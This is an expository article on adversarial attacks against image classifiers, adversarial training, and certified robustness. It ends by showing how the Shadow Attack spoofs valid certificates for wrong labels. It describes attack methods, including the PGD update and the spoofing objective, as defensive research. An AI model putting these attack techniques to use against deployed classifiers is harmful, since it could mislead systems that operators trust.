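# Exploitable robustness certificates and robust overfitting in adversarial training

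## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and certificates

Research on adversarial robustness studies inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. Most of it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Such a network may label nearly every picture in a test set correctly and still fail when an attacker changes the pixels by amounts no viewer would notice. The two main responses are adversarial training and certification. In adversarial training, researchers train the network on attacked pictures and then measure how often it withstands attack. In certification, they compute a distance from a given input within which no change can alter the prediction. Both results are reported as percentages, but the first covers only the attacks that were tried, while the second covers every change within a chosen distance.

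An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, though a person would still give it the original label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs by searching for the change that most increased a network's prediction error. The changes were hardly perceptible, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical to people, only one of which the network labels "panda".

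Such small changes can suffice because their effects add up across many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear score, a weighted sum of n input values whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by εmn. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the score rises by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.03 if the weights are all of similar size. The paper proposes that neural networks have the same weakness because engineers design them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train.

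### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Testing a claim that a network is robust requires a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know and which changes to the input are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label, as when a malware writer wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless.

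The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which means knowing the model's architecture and weights and being able to compute its gradients. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this as the most common setting for evaluations, because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. An older reason, borrowed from cryptography, is that a designer should not count on keeping the workings of a defence secret.

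An attacker's capabilities are usually described by a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed size of the change δ to an input, measured in a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the size of an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could turn one value from black to white, or shift a thousand values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

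A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values per picture. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to change at once, which makes an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. A guarantee that holds to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 leaves much of that budget uncovered, but it does cover a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says more generally that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

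Norm budgets also represent real attackers poorly, since an attacker may rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede this and call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a system that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, so testing with it can expose weakness even if it cannot establish safety.

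For a fixed threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Averaging over a few thousand test inputs is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but sampling random changes to an input gives no comparable estimate of the worst one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not sample at random. Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually intractable for networks of useful size, so attacks and certificates both approximate it.

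### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attacker with white-box access can compute how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss. The loss, L, is the number that training reduces, and it grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is a single-step attack that shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

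A single large step follows the slope at the starting point only, and the slope may change on the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slope at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered input after t steps, y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's weights and s is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel, and taking its sign means that each pixel moves by s, up or down. Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. (This is the ℓ∞ version. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker usually steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length and projects back into a ball.)

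*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 7 PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A pixel of value 100 can range from 92 to 108 under this budget. If the attack starts at 100 and the gradient stays positive, four steps bring the pixel to 108 and the projection cancels the other three. In practice, PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluators repeat it from several starting points because separate runs can end at different local maxima of the loss.

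Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. The same paper gave it the form that has become standard:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause on one example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average. If training could drive this average close to zero, attacks within the budget would succeed on only a negligible share of inputs.

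In each round of training, the programmer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked pictures, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The next round produces new attacked pictures because the old ones were made for the previous weights. Danskin's theorem justifies computing the weight gradient at the attacked picture, provided that the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Mądry and his colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for ordinary networks, and rely instead on the observation that the training loss falls steadily.

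PGD only approximates the inner maximum. It finds an allowed change with a high loss but may miss a worse one. Adversarial training therefore reduces a loss that can be lower than the true worst case. A network that overfits its training examples or its training attack may reduce this loss without resisting attacks on new inputs.

Researchers have studied the size of the shortfall by experiment. In support of PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. The choice of attack still mattered in their own results. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Under attacks with the same budget, the same network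 classified 56.1% correctly after the single-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps. These last three figures are attack-tested accuracies, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack. Each stronger attack brought the figure closer to the robust accuracy, which nobody had measured.

Even a long PGD attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a version that the network classified as a two.

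### Three families of certificate

A certificate is a computed guarantee that the prediction is constant within a stated distance of an input, called the certified radius. The guarantee does not depend on any particular attack. Exact certifiers search the whole budget with a logical or integer-programming solver and either find a change that alters the prediction or prove that none exists. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. The alternative is a conservative certifier, which may fail to certify an input even when the network is robust there. Most conservative certificates belong to one of three families.

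**Randomized smoothing** builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding random noise to many copies of an input, running the existing classifier on each copy and returning the label with the most votes. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived a certificate from this idea and applied it to large networks. They used the mathematics of differential privacy, a method of adding noise to computations on a database so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of results. Here pixels take the place of records. In the simplest case, a small change to the picture can multiply or divide each label's average score by at most some factor k. A leading label whose score is more than k² times the runner-up's therefore stays ahead, because at worst its score is divided by k and the runner-up's is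 multiplied by k.

That guarantee was valid but smaller than it needed to be. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius obtainable from the vote shares alone:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm, and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel. pA and pB are the probabilities that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the picture the winning label and the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(q) with probability q. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, and no change to the picture of ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

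The proof is based on the worst case. Of all the base classifiers with the observed vote share, the one that would lose votes fastest as the picture moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For that classifier, a shift of length d lowers the winning share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the votes, and this minimum falls to one half at a shift of 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works inside, so the method applies to networks of any size. The base classifier does need to cope well with noise, so Cohen and his co-authors trained theirs on noisy pictures.

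The certifier estimates the probabilities pA and pB from a sample, because it cannot run the network on every possible noisy copy. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on pA. It then uses this bound as pA and sets pB to 1 − pA, the largest value pB could have, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the bound does not exceed one half, the certifier abstains. The failure rate α, the chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large, was 0.001.

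This sampling limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If the true share were p, all n votes would agree with probability pⁿ. When they do all agree, the smallest share that the certifier cannot rule out at failure rate α satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. The radius grows very slowly with more votes. A hundred unanimous votes give 1.5σ, ten thousand give 3.2σ, and a million give only about 4.3σ.

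A larger σ raises this ceiling, but heavy noise also obscures the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and his co-authors reported in 2019 a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. To reach 3.0, they had to double the noise level that worked best at 1.0, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 57% to 44%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

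**Bound propagation** carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, each pixel starts as the interval from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. A linear layer with weight matrix W and offset b maps a vector of interval midpoints μ to Wμ + b and a vector of half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. The usual activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so the certifier applies them to both ends of each interval. If the lower bound on the predicted label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, the prediction cannot change within the budget.

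The intervals always contain the true values, but they may contain a good deal else. Two lines of arithmetic show why:

x lies in [0.4, 0.6]

x − x lies in [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2]

The true answer is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary independently. Units within a network layer all depend on the same pixels, so the same overestimation occurs at each layer and can accumulate until the output intervals overlap and the certifier cannot issue a certificate. This error can leave robust inputs uncertified, but it doesn't make certificates false.

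Gowal and colleagues removed much of this slack by including the interval bounds in the training loss, so that the network learned weights for which the bounds were fairly tight. Their method reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training reduces a lower bound. It was also faster, taking 3.5 seconds per pass over the data on a small MNIST network, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with 7 PGD steps. The bounds were still somewhat loose for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, where they showed that the worst-case error rate was at most 55.88%, while a much slower solver lowered that limit to 49.98% for the same network.

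**Lipschitz methods** use a single bound K on the whole network's sensitivity, which guarantees that an input change of ℓ2 length d moves the vector of output scores by at most Kd. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) certifies the radius M / (√2 K), where the margin M is the score of the predicted label minus the highest other score. The factor √2 appears because a change of a given length in the score vector can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2 times that length. With a margin of 3 and K = 10, the certified radius is about 0.21.

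It is hard to find a K that is both valid and small. The standard method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results, as though every layer could stretch the same change by its maximum amount. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give K = 1,024, regardless of how the layers interact. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their K was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so the certified radii were probably far too small. (They might have missed a steeper slope, in which case the true ratio is lower.) Their remedy was again to put the bound into the training loss. K is computed only once per network, and each certificate then takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but they work with fewer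 architectures and often certify smaller radii.

### How the three accuracies are ordered

An attack and a certificate close in on the same unknown distance from opposite sides. For a correctly classified input, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, describe the certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the size of any successful attack as an upper bound on it. Counted over a whole test set at one budget, this becomes

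certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack-tested accuracy

If the model classifies an input correctly and the certificate covers the whole budget, no allowed change produces a wrong label, so the input counts towards robust accuracy. If the model classifies an input correctly under every allowed change, it also does so under the changes that an attack tried. Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable only if they refer to the same model, test inputs, norm and budget.

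The left-hand inequality also requires the certificates to be sound, meaning that whatever the certifier guarantees is true. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make certificates unsound, and those from randomized smoothing are sound only with high probability. At α = 0.001, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average, so Cohen and colleagues call their figures approximate certified accuracy.

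Gowal and colleagues' results for two training methods show how much we can infer from the two outer figures. The table converts the published error rates into accuracies.

| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Training method | Unaltered inputs | Attack-tested (PGD) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Interval bounds | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial training | 99.41% | 98.66% | No useful bound |
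| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, ε = 1/255 | Interval bounds | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, ε = 1/255 | Adversarial training | 48.48% | 29.97% | No useful bound |

For the MNIST network trained on interval bounds, robust accuracy lies between 97.77% and 97.89%, a gap of 12 pictures in 10,000. The adversarially trained MNIST network has higher accuracy under attack, but without a useful certificate, its robust accuracy could be above or below that range. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is more than three times that of the interval-trained network, but these results show only that its robust accuracy is between 0 and 29.97%.

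## What a certificate proves and what it leaves open

A certificate of radius r on an input x guarantees one fact about a classifier F:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

This formula includes neither the correct label nor the origin of x, which may have come straight from a camera or from an attacker. It also covers only one input at a time. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, but they too call this guarantee local, and they observe that papers often leave out what it implies for a model's behaviour as a whole.

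An argument from "this prediction has a certificate" to "this system is secure" needs five further premises:

1. The certified label is correct.
2. The attacker's change stays inside the certified region.
3. Seeing the certificate does not help the attacker.
4. The system does no harm by refusing to answer when it cannot certify a prediction.
5. The computed radius is right.

The premises about the label and the region can be false even when the certifier works perfectly, because they concern facts that are not in the formula.

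### Certified labels can be wrong

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate may belong to a correct label or to an incorrect one, so its existence does not reveal whether anyone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores the picture and gives the same class 0.75 of the votes every time. Take two classes and noise of σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674), or about 0.34. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, this classifier certifies every input and labels half of them wrongly. All of these certificates are true, since the prediction never changes. (The radius is finite only because the formula allows for the least stable classifier with those vote shares.)

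The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the point may look obvious. It shows that a certificate does not prove that a label is correct, but it does not establish how often certified labels are correct in practice.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 to two ImageNet classifiers. One is ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The other is a larger vision transformer that receives each noisy picture after a diffusion model has cleaned it. For both, the paper lists the share of pictures certified and the certified accuracy. If these terms have their usual meaning, dividing the certified accuracy by the share certified gives the fraction of certificates that were issued for a correct label.

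| Classifier | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 81% |

For both classifiers, labels certified at the larger radius were more reliable. But the transformer, which had the higher certified accuracy at both radii, also issued the less reliable certificates. At radius 0.25, three in ten of its certified labels were wrong without any attack. (It also voted on 10,000 noisy copies against 2,000 for ResNet-50, which makes certificates slightly easier to obtain.)

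These frequencies describe ordinary pictures and may not hold for pictures an attacker has chosen. An attacker can search specifically for wrong labels with large radii, as in the spoofing attack of *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). Cullen and colleagues say that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. In their view, the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. That signal is also weak, because ResNet-50 left 45% of the test pictures uncertified at radius 0.5. An operator who treated every missing certificate as a sign of attack would suspect almost half of all ordinary pictures.

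### Labelled test inputs and unlabelled inputs in use

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. If the original input is classified correctly, the radius is also a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Researchers can check whether the classification is correct in a test, where they know the correct labels, but a deployed classifier receives inputs without labels. If an input is already an adversarial example, the different prediction may be the correct one.

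Mangal and colleagues extend the inequality between certified and robust accuracy from a test set to the population it was drawn from. They assume that the correct label is constant within ε of every unaltered input, and that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. For ResNet-50 at radius 0.25, the result means that the classifier should still label about 54% of new inputs correctly under any attack within that radius, but an operator cannot use it to identify which inputs those are.

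This figure also has sampling error. Because smoothing is slow, researchers typically test it on 500 images, 1% of ImageNet's validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the population figure could be up to 5.5 percentage points below the measured one, at 95% confidence.

A deployed system can run the certifier on each input, return the prediction if the certificate covers ε, and abstain otherwise. Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes this check is not an adversarial example. Their theorem and the one by Cullen and colleagues make different assumptions about the attacker, so the two are compatible even though they seem to contradict each other.

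Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the classifier assigns label A below 0.5 and label B above it. The original input is at 0 and its correct label is A. An attacker moves it to 0.8. The classifier now assigns B, and the certifier correctly reports that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.3. This is a valid certificate on an adversarial example, as Cullen and colleagues describe.

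If the operator assumes that attackers can move an input by up to 0.8, the system requires a radius of at least 0.8 and refuses to answer. It would refuse after any successful attack within that budget. The original lies at most 0.8 from the received input, so a certificate covering 0.8 would mean that both have the same label and the attack failed. If the operator assumes a budget of only 0.3, the system returns the wrong label. The theorem of Mangal and colleagues therefore holds only if the attacker stays within the assumed budget, which the certifier cannot check.

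Passing the check also shows only that the prediction matches the one for the original input. If the classifier mislabelled the original, the same wrong label can pass with a valid certificate.

For some threat models, the region that the defender must certify differs from the region that the attacker can reach. Zargarbashi and colleagues define the region to certify as the set of all inputs from which an attacker could have produced the received one. With an ordinary distance, the two regions are the same ball, because the distance from x to x′ equals the distance from x′ to x. They may differ for text. For example, if the attacker inserts words, the certificate has to cover the texts obtained by deleting words from the received input.

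Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a check for deployment that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. After the 50 runs that choose the label, it runs the network once more instead of 1,950 times. The guarantee is only that, in expectation, the check approves a prediction that an attack has changed for at most 5% of inputs. An approval therefore proves nothing about a particular input, and the error rate within a single class may exceed 5%.

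### Changes outside the certified region

Rotating a picture slightly, or shifting it by one pixel, makes little difference to a viewer but can produce a large distance in pixel values. For example, if a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background shifts sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn from white to black and another 20 from black to white. With values from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 length of this change is √40, or about 6.3, which is more than twice the ImageNet radius of 3.0 in Cohen et al.'s results.

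A ball large enough to contain such shifts would also contain changes that erase the object, so enlarging it is not a good remedy. Mangal and colleagues note more generally that an ℓp ball cannot represent the set of a picture's rotations. Researchers therefore certify against rotation by bounding its parameters, such as the angle, which produces a separate certificate with its own threat model.

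Even an attacker who makes only small pixel changes can leave the region by distributing them differently. Cullen and colleagues work out how far an ℓp certificate of radius r protects against changes measured in another norm, ℓq, when the input has d values. If q is smaller than p, the protection extends to the same distance r. If q is larger, it extends only to

r × d^(1/q − 1/p)

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of up to r/√d, where d is the number of input values. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An attacker who changes every value by one such step moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, well outside the certified radius. The certificate does not rule out an adversarial example at that distance,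 but the calculation does not show that one exists.

Mangal and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues, defend robustness within the narrow ℓp ball as a minimal requirement. They also doubt that anyone could certify the broader property people care about, that a classifier makes the same prediction for all images that look alike. Nobody has a formal definition of looking alike. A second neural network could measure similarity instead, but an attacker might fool both networks, and the certificate would then be unsound. On this view, defenders who want a proof have to accept a narrow region. Critics can grant this and still object to presenting the proof as protection against attackers in general.

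### Correct labels can change inside the region

A constant prediction is desirable only when the correct label is constant too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for altered pictures that were within the budget but that people would label differently from the original. If the model keeps its old prediction on such a picture, they call it an invariance adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

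The experiment used MNIST digits and ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.4 allows black pixels to rise to 0.4 and white pixels to fall to 0.6, which is enough to fade one stroke and sketch in another. For each of 100 test digits, a program applied small rotations and shifts to digits of other classes, picked the closest match, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

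At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had trained and certified, with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits for that budget, its predictions matched the original test labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its predictions matched the human labels 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the proof behind the 87% figure was mathematically correct. Certified accuracy uses the label of the original picture, so a network that still outputs "3" after the digit has become a 5 counts as a success.

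Two properties of MNIST help explain how a network can reach high certified accuracy in this way. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains few pictures that would expose the error. The dataset also has regularities that survive large pixel changes but have little to do with the shape of a digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits as well as attacking them, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

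Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because pixel distance does not match human judgement. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture, a change of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier whose prediction is constant within a distance of 19 gives both pictures the same label, and one whose prediction is constant only over a much shorter distance may be fooled by a change no viewer would notice. A distance that always matched human judgement would avoid this choice, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify any picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

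For photographs, this is so far mostly a concern at larger radii. The pineapple is 25 times further away than the largest radius in the ImageNet table above. Small objects are an exception, since a much smaller change can cover them. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, can reliably mislead human labellers.

Mangal and colleagues' theorem about labelled tests excludes such cases because it assumes that the correct label is constant throughout the ball. They consider the assumption mild and cite evidence that differently labelled pictures in standard datasets lie well apart. But that evidence concerns pictures already in the datasets, and the altered digits were new pictures lying between them. More than a fifth of the alterations succeeded at a budget of 0.3, so researchers need to check label stability separately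 at whatever radius they report. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise advises researchers to choose their radii carefully.

Defenders of certification can answer that a certificate only ever promised stability, and that stability is worth having. If the classifier labels an input correctly and the correct label is constant within the radius, every attack within that radius fails, including attacks not yet invented. Testing with PGD cannot establish this. Cullen and colleagues agree that an attacker who stays within the certified distance cannot change the prediction. They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other safeguards. They call for research on this prediction about human behavior but offer no measurements of their own.

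## Valid certificates for wrong answers

A spoofed certificate is a valid certificate for a wrong label, which an attacker obtains by altering the input. Ordinary attacks rarely produce a useful one. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction stops just past the decision boundary, where the certified radius is close to 0. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius this small would probably lead an operator to inspect the input. To get past a system that acts only on certified predictions, the attacker needs a wrong label with a large radius, which requires a larger change to the input.

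### How far an attacker must move an input

Suppose that a classifier F gives an unaltered input x the label A with certified radius R, and gives the altered input x′ a different label B with certified radius R′. The two certified balls cannot overlap, because any point inside both would need two labels at once. To see what this implies about distance, suppose that x′ were closer to x than R + R′, and take the point

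z = x + (R / (R + R′)) · (x′ − x)

on the line between them. Its distance from x is R/(R + R′) times ‖x′ − x‖, which is less than R, so F(z) = A by the certificate at x. Its distance from x′ is R′/(R + R′) times ‖x′ − x‖, which is less than R′, so F(z) = B by the certificate at x′. These cannot both be true, and therefore

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R + R′

The argument works in any norm, as long as both certificates are sound and use the same one. (For two randomized-smoothing certificates at α = 0.001, it holds with probability at least 0.998.)

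An attacker therefore has to move the input by R to leave the original ball, and by at least R′ more to obtain a spoofed radius of R′. In the earlier example of points on a line, the radii were 0.5 and 0.3, and the attacker moved the input by 0.8, the minimum. Attacks on images usually have to move the input farther than the minimum, because certificates are conservative and leave uncertified space between the two balls.

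The inequality also helps an operator who accepts only predictions with a radius of at least r. If the original input has the correct label and radius R, an attacker needs a change of at least R + r to get a wrong answer accepted. With R and r both at 0.5, the system gives the correct label or refuses to answer for any change shorter than 1.0. A higher r gives more protection, but the system refuses more unaltered inputs.

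### The Shadow Attack

The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses*, modifies PGD in two ways. It works on many noisy copies of the input instead of one, and it replaces the limit on the length of the change with penalties on what a viewer would notice. Against randomized smoothing, the attacker picks a wrong label ȳ and looks for the change δ that minimises

average over noise η of L(θ, x + δ + η, ȳ) + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·TV(δ) + λ₃·D(δ)

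The average is small only when the network labels nearly every noisy copy ȳ, and the certifier assigns a large radius under the same condition. An ordinary adversarial example can fool the network at one point without its wrong label winning the certifier's vote over noisy copies.

The other three terms are the penalties, and the weights λ set their relative importance:

- C(δ) grows with the average change in each colour channel, which limits the overall size of the alteration.
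- TV(δ), the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so it favours smooth changes. It ignores a uniform shift of the whole picture, which is why the attack also needs C(δ).
- D(δ) grows when the changes to red, green and blue differ, so the attack tends to make pixels lighter or darker without altering their hue.

None of these penalties prevents δ from having a large ℓ2 norm. A smooth darkening of half the image can keep all three low and still lie far outside the certified ball.

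In the main experiments, the attack used 400 noisy copies and 300 optimisation steps. If every step uses all the copies, the attack makes 120,000 passes through the network for each wrong label tried, roughly as many as Cohen and colleagues' certifier needs for one certificate. The attack requires white-box access. It found an adversarial example for every picture on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version restricted to changing all three colour channels identically succeeded 98.5% of the time.

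The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered pictures with those of the attacked, mislabelled ones.

| Test set | Noise σ | Unaltered pictures | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

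*Breaking certified defenses* summarises these results as showing larger average radii for attacked pictures than for natural ones. That is true throughout CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it holds only at σ = 0.25, where the difference was just 0.01. At the two higher noise levels, the spoofed radii were nearly 40% smaller than the natural ones. One likely reason is that the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, because trying them all would have taken too much computation. They chose the ten by label number, not by how easily the attack could produce them.

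That ImageNet gap can't reliably detect attacks because the radii of the two groups overlap too much. At σ = 1.0, the averages differed by 0.40, while the standard deviation was 0.52 for unaltered pictures and 0.32 for attacked ones. Any minimum radius that stopped most of the spoofed certificates would also reject many genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, a minimum radius would tend to reject unaltered pictures more often than attacked ones, because the attacked pictures had larger radii.

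The researchers also attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier whose developers had trained it on adversarial examples made for the smoothed version. At σ = 0.5, this training raised the average natural radius from 0.47 to 0.60, but the average spoofed radius was still 0.65. By the inequality above, the attacker now had to make a change of at least 1.25 on average, up from 1.12, if each pair of averages covers the same pictures. The attack was evidently able to make the longer change. (This test used only 40% of the pictures in the main experiment.)

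### Spoofing certificates from bound propagation

The same idea works against certifiers that use no noise. CROWN-IBP, like the method of Gowal and colleagues, trains networks with a loss that includes the bounds from bound propagation. The Shadow Attack keeps the weights fixed and uses this loss to search for an altered picture whose bounds rule out every label except a wrong one. If the original was correctly certified at a budget of 8/255, the inequality requires a change of at least 16/255 to some pixel value.

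*Breaking certified defenses* reports its CIFAR-10 results as error rates. For unaltered pictures, an error is a wrong label or a missing certificate. For attacked pictures, an error is a failed attack, meaning the picture gets a correct label or no certificate. Each share below is 100% minus the average error rate.

| ℓ∞ budget | Networks | Unaltered, certified with the correct label | Attacked, certified with a wrong label |
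|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
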